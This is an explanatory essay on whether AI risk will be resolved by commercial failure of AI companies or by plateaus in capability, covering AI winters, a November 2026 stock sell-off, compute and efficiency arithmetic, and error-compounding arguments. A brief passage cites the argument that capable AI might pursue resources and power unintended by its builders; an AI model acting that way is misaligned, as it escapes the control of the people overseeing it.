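# Will AI safety problems be resolved by the failure of AI projects or by limits on capability?

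## What the claim is and what it has to assume

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. Most of its proposals are based on the expectation that AI systems will keep becoming more capable until some could do damage on a very large scale. Some people instead think that the companies building these systems will run out of money, or that the systems will stop improving well before they become dangerous, and that the safety problem will therefore go away without anyone solving it.

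The dispute involves two levels of ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means a single system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, such as drafting a contract, learning an unfamiliar card game and planning a chemistry experiment. Definitions vary. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposed responses to AGI, requires performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field, from physics to negotiation.

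Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 prompted the current debate. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People who hold the view examined here expect that superintelligence will not arrive, or will matter much less than Wang thinks.

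### The argument and its four versions

The view is that AI will not reach dangerous capability, so nobody needs to take special precautions. A dangerous capability is one that would let a system, or someone using it, cause catastrophic harm, such as the ability to talk an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Special precautions are work or rules aimed at that kind of severe risk, including safety research, testing, security, and limits on training or release. A law requiring developers to test each new model for help with biological weapons would count, but an ordinary rule against biased loan software would not.

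The premise comes in four versions. People often run them together, although they rest on quite different evidence.

One version of the claim is that companies will spend more on AI than they can earn from it, investors will leave, and the projects will fail. The result would be an AI winter, a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse after it fails to meet expectations. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, count two so far, after the hype of the 1960s and of the 1980s.

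A more technical version predicts that present methods will stall. Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means using more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network): training a network ten times larger on a much bigger body of text, for instance. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, so a developer that runs twice as many identical chips for the same number of weeks uses twice as much. If the returns from all this dried up, the result would be a plateau, a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of AI capability. It might look like several generations of ever more expensive models with much the same time horizon. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent finishes half of the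 tasks that take a skilled person two hours.)

Some specialists hold this view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained that extrapolation ignores the possibility of a plateau, and that the same logic applied to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually yield transistors smaller than the Planck length. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common the view is among experts.

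The broadest version of the claim is that no machine can become superintelligent, whatever the method or budget. Sotala and Yampolskiy list the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Drew McDermott among those who doubt that this is possible.

Finally, someone can accept that AI will become quite capable but deny that this will give it the power people fear. Much of that fear rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model might design a better training method, and the successor trained with it might design a better one still. The sceptic expects this loop to stall, or expects even a very clever system to have to wait for slow experiments. The psychologist Steven Pinker roughly holds this view. In an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander in September 2026, he wrote that any intelligent system "is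 inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. That answers the complaint that intelligence is too vague to extrapolate, but it doesn't settle how much power the extra intelligence would bring.

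Any of the four would suffice if it were true and strong enough, but they offer very different amounts of safety. When a company fails, its published methods remain, and others can buy its chips and hire its staff. A plateau lasts until someone finds a better method. Only impossibility is permanent, and even a permanent limit helps only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that limits on self-improvement offer no comfort if they lie above human ability. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a system need not be much cleverer than a person to be dangerous, since it could think faster than people and copy itself.

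### From "probably limited" to "nothing need be done"

Even if one version of the claim is probably true, the conclusion does not follow, because that version could still be false. Whether to prepare for that possibility depends on how much effort and money preparation would take and what it would achieve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who speeds toward a cliff and tells the passengers not to worry because the bus will run out of fuel first. The driver may be right, but most passengers would still want him to brake in case he is wrong.

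A little arithmetic makes the missing step visible. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous capability arrives in the period under discussion, *L* the loss to expect if it arrives and nobody has prepared, *r* the fraction of that loss that precautions would avert, and *C* the cost of the precautions. On ordinary expected-value reasoning they are worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

As an invented example, if *p* is 5 percent and *r* is 10 percent, precautions are worth taking as long as they cost less than half a percent of the loss. All four versions of the premise bear on the left-hand side of this inequality, mainly by lowering *p*, and none bears on *C*.

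Sotala and Yampolskiy seem to have had a similar idea. They allow that doing nothing could be reasonable if near-term AGI seemed extremely unlikely (a tiny *p*), if it seemed too early for any proposal to reduce the risk (a tiny *r*), or if the proposals seemed too expensive (a large *C*). They then compare AGI with asteroid impacts, which people think are worth studying despite the low odds.

Two cautions apply to this sort of reasoning. First, Yampolskiy answers those who think superintelligence almost impossible by multiplying their tiny probability by "the infinite value of the Universe", but an infinite *L* would justify any precaution against anything conceivable, at any finite cost. Second, precautions differ widely in cost, so a forecast of limits could be strong enough to undermine the case for a worldwide halt to training but far too weak to undermine the case for a research grant.

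A middle course is to wait until danger shows up in tests. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger precautions. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. If a model falls below the threshold, its developer can make an inability argument, which is the claim that a system is safe because tests show it cannot cause the harm in question. In this example, the company would argue that it may release the model because the model failed every break-in the testers set. An inability argument covers one existing system, and the developer has to make it again for the next. The view examined here needs more support because it is a forecast about every future system.

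### How earlier surveys classed the view

Sotala and Yampolskiy filed it under "do nothing", the first heading in their review of what society might do about AGI. Completely ignoring the risk, they wrote, would seem to require a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI poses no major risk even if somebody creates it.
3. People can do very little effective work on the problem at this stage.
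4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

They reject all four. On remoteness, they note that experts disagree widely about when AGI will come, and infer that nobody should be very confident that it is near or far. They think AGI would probably carry major risk, because AGIs seem likely to gain great power and because human values are hard to specify in a machine. Against the claim that it is too early, they point to research already under way and to the advantage of learning that a class of designs is unsafe before anyone has invested heavily in it. They answer the last proposition by saying that much about present-day humans is worth preserving.

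The list is useful, but it leaves out cost, which the paper names a little earlier as a possible reason for doing nothing. It also overlooks that a person can arrive at a small risk without being confident of any single proposition. Someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance, gives it a 20 percent chance of being dangerous if it comes, and gives early safety work a 20 percent chance of helping ends up with a less than 1 percent chance that all three hold. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues this way when he says that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps, any of which may fail. Even so, a 1 percent chance of helping to avert a catastrophe is worth a lot, so the argument again depends on what the precautions cost.

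Later surveys covered a wider range of objections. Yampolskiy sorted objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety work itself, ethics, bias and miscellaneous objections. Arguments from limits appear in two of these groups. The priorities group includes "too far" and "no obvious path to get to AGI from current AI", and the technical group includes the claims that superintelligence and self-improvement are impossible. None of the six covers the commercial failure of AI companies, which has since become a familiar part of the argument. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) grouped objections by the kind of mistake they thought people were making: illusions about time, the inference from "we are unsure" to "don't worry", the belief that something else takes priority, and the belief that something is impossible. They also distinguished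 denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent.

Sorting views by type of error assumes that they are errors, and both surveys were written by people who reject the sceptical position. The surveys are useful for finding sceptical arguments but a poor basis for judging them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position systematically, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon among the exceptions. Anyone who wants the strongest form of the case has to assemble it from interviews, letters and newspaper columns.

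Turchin and colleagues rank outcomes on a scale of five levels of safety, from a world in which at least one human being survives the creation of powerful AI to one in which a benevolent superintelligence gives people the best possible future. The middle level is "No AI", where no catastrophe happens because there is no AI to cause one, either because the world enforces a comprehensive ban or because the technology never progresses to AGI or superintelligence. They count this outcome as acceptable. The hopeful sceptic is right that if dangerous AI never came, nobody would have to control it, though people would also forgo the cures and longer lives possible at the higher levels.

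But the scale grades outcomes without showing how likely they are. Turchin and colleagues list an AI winter among the things that would delay AI. They think the only economic event that could slow it much is a large-scale collapse, since the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development. They also allow for technical impossibility but see no reason at present to assume it.

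### Limits and motives

People often pair this claim with a different one, that capable AI would be harmless because it would not want to hurt anybody. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that evolution built the desire to control resources and influence others into people, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. The usual reply, which Sotala and Yampolskiy take from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, is that acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could start pursuing them even if nobody intended it to.

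That dispute assumes that capable systems will arrive. Evidence of a plateau therefore has no bearing on it, and a proof that powerful machines seek more power would not matter to someone who expects no powerful machines. The two claims also differ on misuse, since a system with no motives can still help a person with bad ones, but a system that lacks the ability cannot. Pinker holds a version of both views, which is one reason exchanges with him tend to shift from one to the other.

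### Who draws the conclusion

Pinker thinks that something needs to be done about AI safety. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls the scepticism about doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and the essay is subtitled as an explanation of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He went further in his September letter, where he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. The report adds that he named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents as risks he takes seriously, and called for careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

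Others take a similar position. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, thinks that an AI researcher who recently warned of catastrophe was wrong about the timing and exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. But in remarks that appear in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he called the researcher's account of the leading laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, suggests that the ceiling on intelligence may not be very high and worries relatively little about extinction. Yet he told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a policy of pausing AI.

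Sceptical columnists make similar concessions. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* rejects talk of superintelligence but adds that "AI needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm". In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism dismiss putting a probability on AI catastrophe, but say that developers and governments must account for real risks. Even Jordan Schachtel, who calls the feared superintelligence a monster that doesn't exist, grants that the technology "must be tested, monitored, and even restricted at times", in a column reposted by Welborn (2026) in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*.

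Others did draw the conclusion, or came close. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is too scarce to waste on unlikely futures such as AGI, and Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, as saying that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be worth considering now. They also quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 called serious study of AGI safety "futile" without an understanding of AGI, like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars, though he did not object to raising awareness.

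A recent example is Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026). The column argues that Anthropic's experiments showed limited capabilities under controlled conditions, lists forecasts by the company's chief executive that it says were wrong, and opposes regulation. It also argues that American restraint would not stop China. Nordmann and Dennett likewise rely on the claim that attention is scarce, and Littman on the claim that starting early is futile. Each argument depends on a premise about the drawbacks or usefulness of precautions, which a forecast of limits cannot establish.

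## The case that AI companies and projects will fail

Commercial failure is the version of the premise that can be partly tested against company accounts and share prices. It also requires the least knowledge of AI to assess, because a technology can work well and still lose money for the people who sell it, as air travel often has for airline shareholders.

### How the money could run out

An AI developer has to buy or rent chips to train a model before the model earns anything. After release, the developer also pays for chips and electricity every time somebody uses the model. Makers of ordinary software barely have this second cost, because one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and the average subscriber uses $8 worth of computing. That leaves $12 for training, salaries and everything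 else. But a subscriber who runs long programming tasks might use $60 worth, and the company would lose $40 a month on that customer.

Higher prices would fix this if competitors raised theirs too. Marcus told AFP in 2025 that margins were thin because the systems are expensive to run and "everybody has the same product". A customer who dislikes a price rise can move to a rival in a few minutes. A developer also can't easily save money by skipping its next training run, because a rival's next model would then take its customers.

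Investors and lenders have to cover the difference between an AI developer's costs and its revenue, and they do so because they expect far larger revenue later. If they stop expecting that, the developer can't pay for its next training run. Data-centre builders cancel orders, chip sales drop, and chipmakers' falling share prices give investors another reason to leave. The developer eventually loses access to compute, which is how a loss of funding could limit AI capability.

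In August 2023, less than a year into the boom, Marcus wrote in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* that company valuations assumed trillion-dollar markets, while revenue from generative AI was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He allowed that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called this "mighty speculative". He also wrote, in a passage that Jerz reproduces on a university website under the same title, that talk of imminent AGI raises share prices and start-up valuations. If he is right, investment depends partly on beliefs about future capability, and investors could withdraw even while current products are selling well. He expects the products to disappoint for mostly technical reasons, such as their tendency to state falsehoods.

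Marcus has been less accurate about timing. In early 2025, in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, he gave reasons to think that the bubble's deflation "may have already started". Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, were down 17.75 percent so far that year, and Microsoft seemed to be pulling out of data-centre contracts. Nvidia's shares rose to a record in October 2026. The argument therefore gives little help with dates, though the rise doesn't refute it, because a bubble can last for years after somebody correctly identifies it.

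### Revenue and capital spending

The figures people quote in this dispute vary considerably in quality. Nvidia is publicly traded, so auditors check its annual accounts. For the fiscal year ending in January 2025, it reported revenue of $130.5 billion and a profit of $72.9 billion. Those are real profits from AI, but Nvidia sells the equipment, so they show only that its customers were willing to spend.

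The developers' own figures are less reliable. In September 2024 the New York Times reported from company documents that OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. Both numbers were unaudited forecasts, but they still suggest that Marcus's rumoured revenue figure of hundreds of millions was out of date within about a year, and that a company could multiply its revenue without getting closer to a profit.

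Private AI companies also often quote annualised revenue, which is normally the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took $1 billion in December has annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it took only $6 billion over the whole year. The figure is usually unaudited, leaves out costs, and is a guide to the year ahead only if customers stay, though it isn't false. Anthropic should provide better figures, because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and now has to publish audited annual accounts.

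The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that companies would build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, or roughly $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Chips age faster than buildings, but if we assume that together they last eight years on average, their owners would have to recover between $625 billion and $875 billion a year before paying for electricity or staff, and before making any profit.

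JP Morgan's forecasts, which nobody can audit, support both sides of the argument. The bank put the funding need for 2026 at around $700 billion and thought that the big cloud companies' cash flows and the high-grade bond market could probably cover all of it. It put the need in 2030 at more than $1.4 trillion, which it thought present markets could not supply. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses that would keep earning if AI disappointed, so Alphabet could keep training models with its advertising revenue even if an independent laboratory went bankrupt. The argument that AI companies will fail because they depend on outside capital is therefore strongest for the independent laboratories now, and gets stronger for every company toward 2030. Even then, a shortage of money would slow the growth of compute, but companies would keep the compute they already had.

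Rich companies also show signs of strain. According to *University of Arizona grad takes helm of Nvidia*, investors were already uneasy by November 2026 about heavy cash use and rising debt at technology companies that used to have plenty of cash. On 1 December, Amazon was seeking another $13 billion from investors through notes convertible into shares.

### What surveys of failed projects measure

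The failure of AI companies is different from the failure of AI projects inside other companies, although critics often cite failed projects as evidence that AI companies will fail. The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put the failure rate of company pilots at 95 percent. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, treated this figure as confirmation of what Marcus had been saying for years.

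The MIT report counted a pilot as a failure if it did not measurably affect the company's profit and loss. The researchers relied on interviews, a questionnaire for business leaders and public announcements of AI projects. They did not test what the models could do. By this definition, a pilot can fail because the model makes too many mistakes, but also because the company's records are disorganized, the staff ignore the new tool, or the twenty minutes a day it saves each employee do not show up in the accounts. The researchers also reported that workers at over 90 percent of the surveyed companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, which suggests that the tools are of some use.

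Later evidence on returns is also weak. ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* cites Goldman Sachs analysts, who found that around two-thirds of executive teams at major US companies had discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most had given no specific evidence of productivity gains. The analysts saw only modest signs that AI adoption was supporting the economy, while worries about outages and cybersecurity incidents were becoming more visible.

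All this is good evidence for the bubble argument, because AI developers can't repay their investors unless customers benefit from what they buy. But it is poor evidence about dangerous capability, since a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network might do nothing for an insurance company's profits.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

For about two weeks in November 2026, the loss of confidence that Marcus had predicted seemed to be happening. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported heavy losses in shares tied to data-centre construction. Voters had backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 percent. The more technology-heavy Nasdaq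 entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 percent from its peak.

A week later Nvidia announced the resignation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, and its shares fell more than 12 percent in early trading that day. They fell another 14 percent on 20 November, when Anthropic's new shares also fell. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that since 6 October Nvidia had fallen 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent.

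Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump pressed for his return. It had turned down Huang's offer to come back only days before. Nvidia's shares gained more than 31 percent in a day and the S&P 500 gained 4.7 percent, according to an AP report carried by WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The S&P 500 still ended the month roughly 6 percent below its record, as AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported. On 1 December, Nvidia's shares were about 34 percent below their October record. Anthropic's shares, which had briefly fallen below their $83 offer price, were at $110.76.

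This was only partly about AI as a business. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), a Reuters report, named circular financing, the leadership crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' election gains as the causes. AP added high interest rates, which make data centres more expensive to finance, and the older fear that AI will never earn enough to justify the investment. The bubble argument predicted the trouble over financing and profits, but not the crisis over the chief executive's private life. Nvidia's shares gained 31 percent when it rehired him, so their earlier price probably reflected a good deal of panic.

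Circular financing could help a loss of confidence spread. Nvidia put much of its cash back into cloud providers, suppliers and the largest AI laboratories. It also used its balance sheet to backstop leases and chip sales, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026), so it took on some of the risk that customers could not pay. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, even though no user of AI has paid anything. While share prices rise, arrangements like this help everyone build faster. When share prices fall, the chipmaker has less to invest, so its customers buy fewer chips and its sales fall too.

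The technology showed no sign of trouble during those weeks. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists new releases from OpenAI, very positive feedback on a new Google model, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, which Mowshowitz credits to the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude. Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants strong precautions, was plainly impressed. But his list doesn't settle much about busts either, because developers had paid for those systems many months before. A shortage of money in November 2026 would show up mainly in the training runs of 2027 and later, and the shortage didn't last long enough to test its effect on them.

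### The two AI winters

A longer collapse followed each of the two waves of hype that Turchin and colleagues count. Governments paid for most AI research in the 1960s, often through military agencies. In 1966 an American committee, ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much, and the government largely stopped funding it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems broke down as the number of possibilities grew. Britain then stopped funding AI research at most universities. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time. This followed a disappointing speech recognition project and an instruction from Congress that the military fund only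 research with a direct military use. Historians usually date this AI winter from 1974 to 1980.

Research continued during those years with less money. A group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Programs like it, known as expert systems, became the basis of the next boom.

In the 1980s companies bought large numbers of expert systems, along with special computers called Lisp machines to run them. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them. The expert systems were expensive to update and made absurd mistakes on cases their developers had not foreseen. DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project wound down in 1992 without reaching its main goals. This AI winter lasted until about 1993, though some historians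 put the end later.

Methods that are important today made progress in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM described a network that had learned backgammon by playing against itself, and played nearly as well as the best humans. Someone who concluded in 1988 that AI was finished would have been right about Lisp machines but would have missed the early versions of the technology behind today's language models.

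Two differences make the next AI winter hard to predict from earlier ones. Earlier AI had few paying customers outside a handful of industries, so a change of mood among officials could end most of the funding. Today's companies have very many users, and some of the revenue from them would survive a crash. However, Tesauro could do important work with a single research laboratory's computers, while nobody can train a leading language model that way, so a modern winter might do more damage to frontier work than earlier ones did.

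### Would a bust make anyone safer?

A bust would probably slow AI down. How much safety that buys depends on how long the delay is and what people do with it, and simple arithmetic gives a feel for the length. If training compute multiplies by *g* every year, the number of years it takes to grow a hundredfold is

*t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

Suppose that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year in a boom, which is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. A hundredfold increase then takes about 2.9 years. If a bust slows growth to 1.5 times a year, the same increase takes about 11.4 years. The hundredfold figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows how much more compute, if any, would produce a given dangerous capability. An extra eight and a half years would greatly help anybody working on safety.

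Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. If a developer's compute grows fivefold and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows fifteenfold. The table shows how much this changes the result.

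| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to 100 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | none | 2.9 |
| 1.5x | none | 11.4 |
| 5x | 3x | 1.7 |
| 1.5x | 3x | 3.1 |
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 5.7 |
| no growth | 3x | 4.2 |

If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the bust delays the hundredfold increase by only about 1.4 years, and even a complete halt in compute growth delays it by two and a half years. If the bust also cuts the efficiency gain to 1.5 times a year, the delay is about four years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress would continue after the loss of funding.

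Some progress in efficiency would surely continue after a bust. Many of the ideas are in published papers, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to use them better. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which worked under American export controls, reported that the chip time for the final training of its V3 model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. But researchers need such experiments to find better methods. They try a great many methods on large clusters of chips, and some can only be shown to work at a large scale. Companies that had just lost their investors would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer people to run them. After a severe bust, efficiency would probably keep improving, but more slowly than the current rate of threefold a year.

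People who expect a bust to change little in the long run often point to the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Pets.com closed, and the telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt. Amazon lost over 90 percent of its market value but survived, and the number of internet users kept rising throughout. People who had paid too much for internet shares lost money, but the crash did not remove the internet's problems, such as online fraud.

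The analogy with optical fibre fits AI models better than the chips that run them. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre in the 1990s, and later companies could use it cheaply for decades. A glut of AI chips would be useful for a much shorter time, because they lose most of their value within several years. A trained model, however, is a file that doesn't wear out. Many developers have released their models for anyone to download, and those copies would still work after the developer had closed. A bankrupt company that had kept its best model secret would still own it, and its creditors would want to sell it.

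Cheap chips could even speed up the remaining developers. A company might use a fifth of its chips for its largest training run and the rest to serve customers. If it lost most of its customers but kept its chips, it could use nearly all the chips for training, and its largest run could grow almost fivefold without the company buying any more. Someone would need to pay for the electricity, but a rich parent company or a government might do so.

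The best reply to these arguments is that AI's progress has depended on growing investment more than the internet's did. Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had. The internet in 2002 already did most of what its users wanted, whereas the danger from AI comes largely from systems that nobody has yet paid to build. If each step toward them requires a training run several times more expensive than the last, investors who refuse to fund one step also prevent the later ones. I find no flaw in this reasoning, but it supports a delay of uncertain length rather than an end to progress, and a loss of investment would not remove the models that people have already trained.

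### What a bust would do to precautions

A delay is useful mainly if people spend it on safety work, and a bust could also take away the money for that work. AI companies pay many of the researchers who study how to control their models, and a company short of cash would be tempted to cut them before the staff who bring in revenue. Charitable funding is also at risk, because much of it comes from technology fortunes. The FTX Future Fund paid for AI safety research, among other things, until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. In the earlier inequality, a bust would lower *p* (the chance of dangerous capability), but it could also lower *r* (how much precautions help).

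Investors do not always react badly to caution, even in a bad month. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Most AI shares were recovering at the time, so the announcement may have contributed little to the rise, but it evidently did not deter buyers.

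Financial trouble at AI companies could make strict regulation more or less likely. The November sell-off began after voters supported limits on data centres, and poorer AI companies would have less to spend on lobbying against rules. But governments also dislike falling markets. Trump said the fall in share prices had "probably" influenced his thinking about Huang, and Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, said his administration "needs the AI stocks to keep inflating". A government in that position might see a strict safety law as another threat to the stock market. After a deep crash, it might instead conclude that AI no longer needed regulating.

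Warnings about AI would lose credibility too, whether or not they deserved to. Many people have heard about superintelligence mostly from companies that were raising money, and after a crash they would reasonably suspect that the talk had been advertising. Marcus is a counterexample to that suspicion, since he has long predicted commercial disappointment and also, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), urged the US Senate in 2023 to consider regulation. Warnings that gave a date would lose the most credibility. A researcher who forecast dangerous AI by 2028 would look foolish if the money ran out in 2027, and might struggle to be heard when another company resumed the work in 2033.

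## The case that present methods will stall

Even a company with unlimited money would fail to build a dangerous system if it used the wrong technology. LeCun, Marcus and others think large language models are the wrong technology because of how the models work and what they learn from. Their arguments matter for safety only if the models stall before they become dangerous.

### Errors that accumulate

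A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each token on the ones before it, including those it generated itself, so a mistake becomes part of the input for the next token. Researchers call such models autoregressive.

LeCun's best-known argument starts here. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer out of the set of acceptable answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still acceptable at the end is then

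(1 − *e*)^*n*

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun called the independence of errors across tokens "a very strong assumption" but concluded that the chance of a nonsensical answer rises exponentially with its length. He described autoregressive language models as "doomed" in his slides at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

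The formula works equally well for the steps of a longer job, such as the commands someone types while breaking into a network.

| Chance of error per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

The top row supports the pessimistic view, since a model that gets 99 steps in 100 right almost never finishes a job of 500 steps. The last column shows a more optimistic result from the same formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with an error rate of *e* per step can manage a job of ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) steps at a success rate of *s*, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible job about ten times longer. LeCun's formula therefore sets no maximum length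 unless something stops *e* from falling.

His assumptions are a bigger problem. A post on a Stanford website, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), accepts the algebra but treats it as an open question whether errors in working systems are independent and unrecoverable. Some theorists still assume they are unrecoverable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the quality of an answer in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier mistake. But a model that can run the code it writes gets an error message when it misnames a variable, and can then fix the name.

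Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long, dull task. They gave them a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without working anything out first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its runs right within 15 turns. The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, as if continuing the pattern of errors. Larger models did this too. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the error rate on repetitive tasks grew with length until accuracy collapsed.

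So errors were not independent, and at first this made results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. Training models to reason in writing before they answer fixed this. The reasoning versions of the same Qwen3 models stayed accurate even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. In another test, which measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, adding up numbers from a list is much easier than real work, so the test shows that one cause of accumulating errors can be fixed but not whether others can.

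Most tokens may also matter very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin an answer, each with a 1 percent chance, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 40 percent of the time, against 0.004 percent if every token carries the same risk. The success rate still falls exponentially with length if the number of important tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues think that number grows more slowly, but they base this on other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

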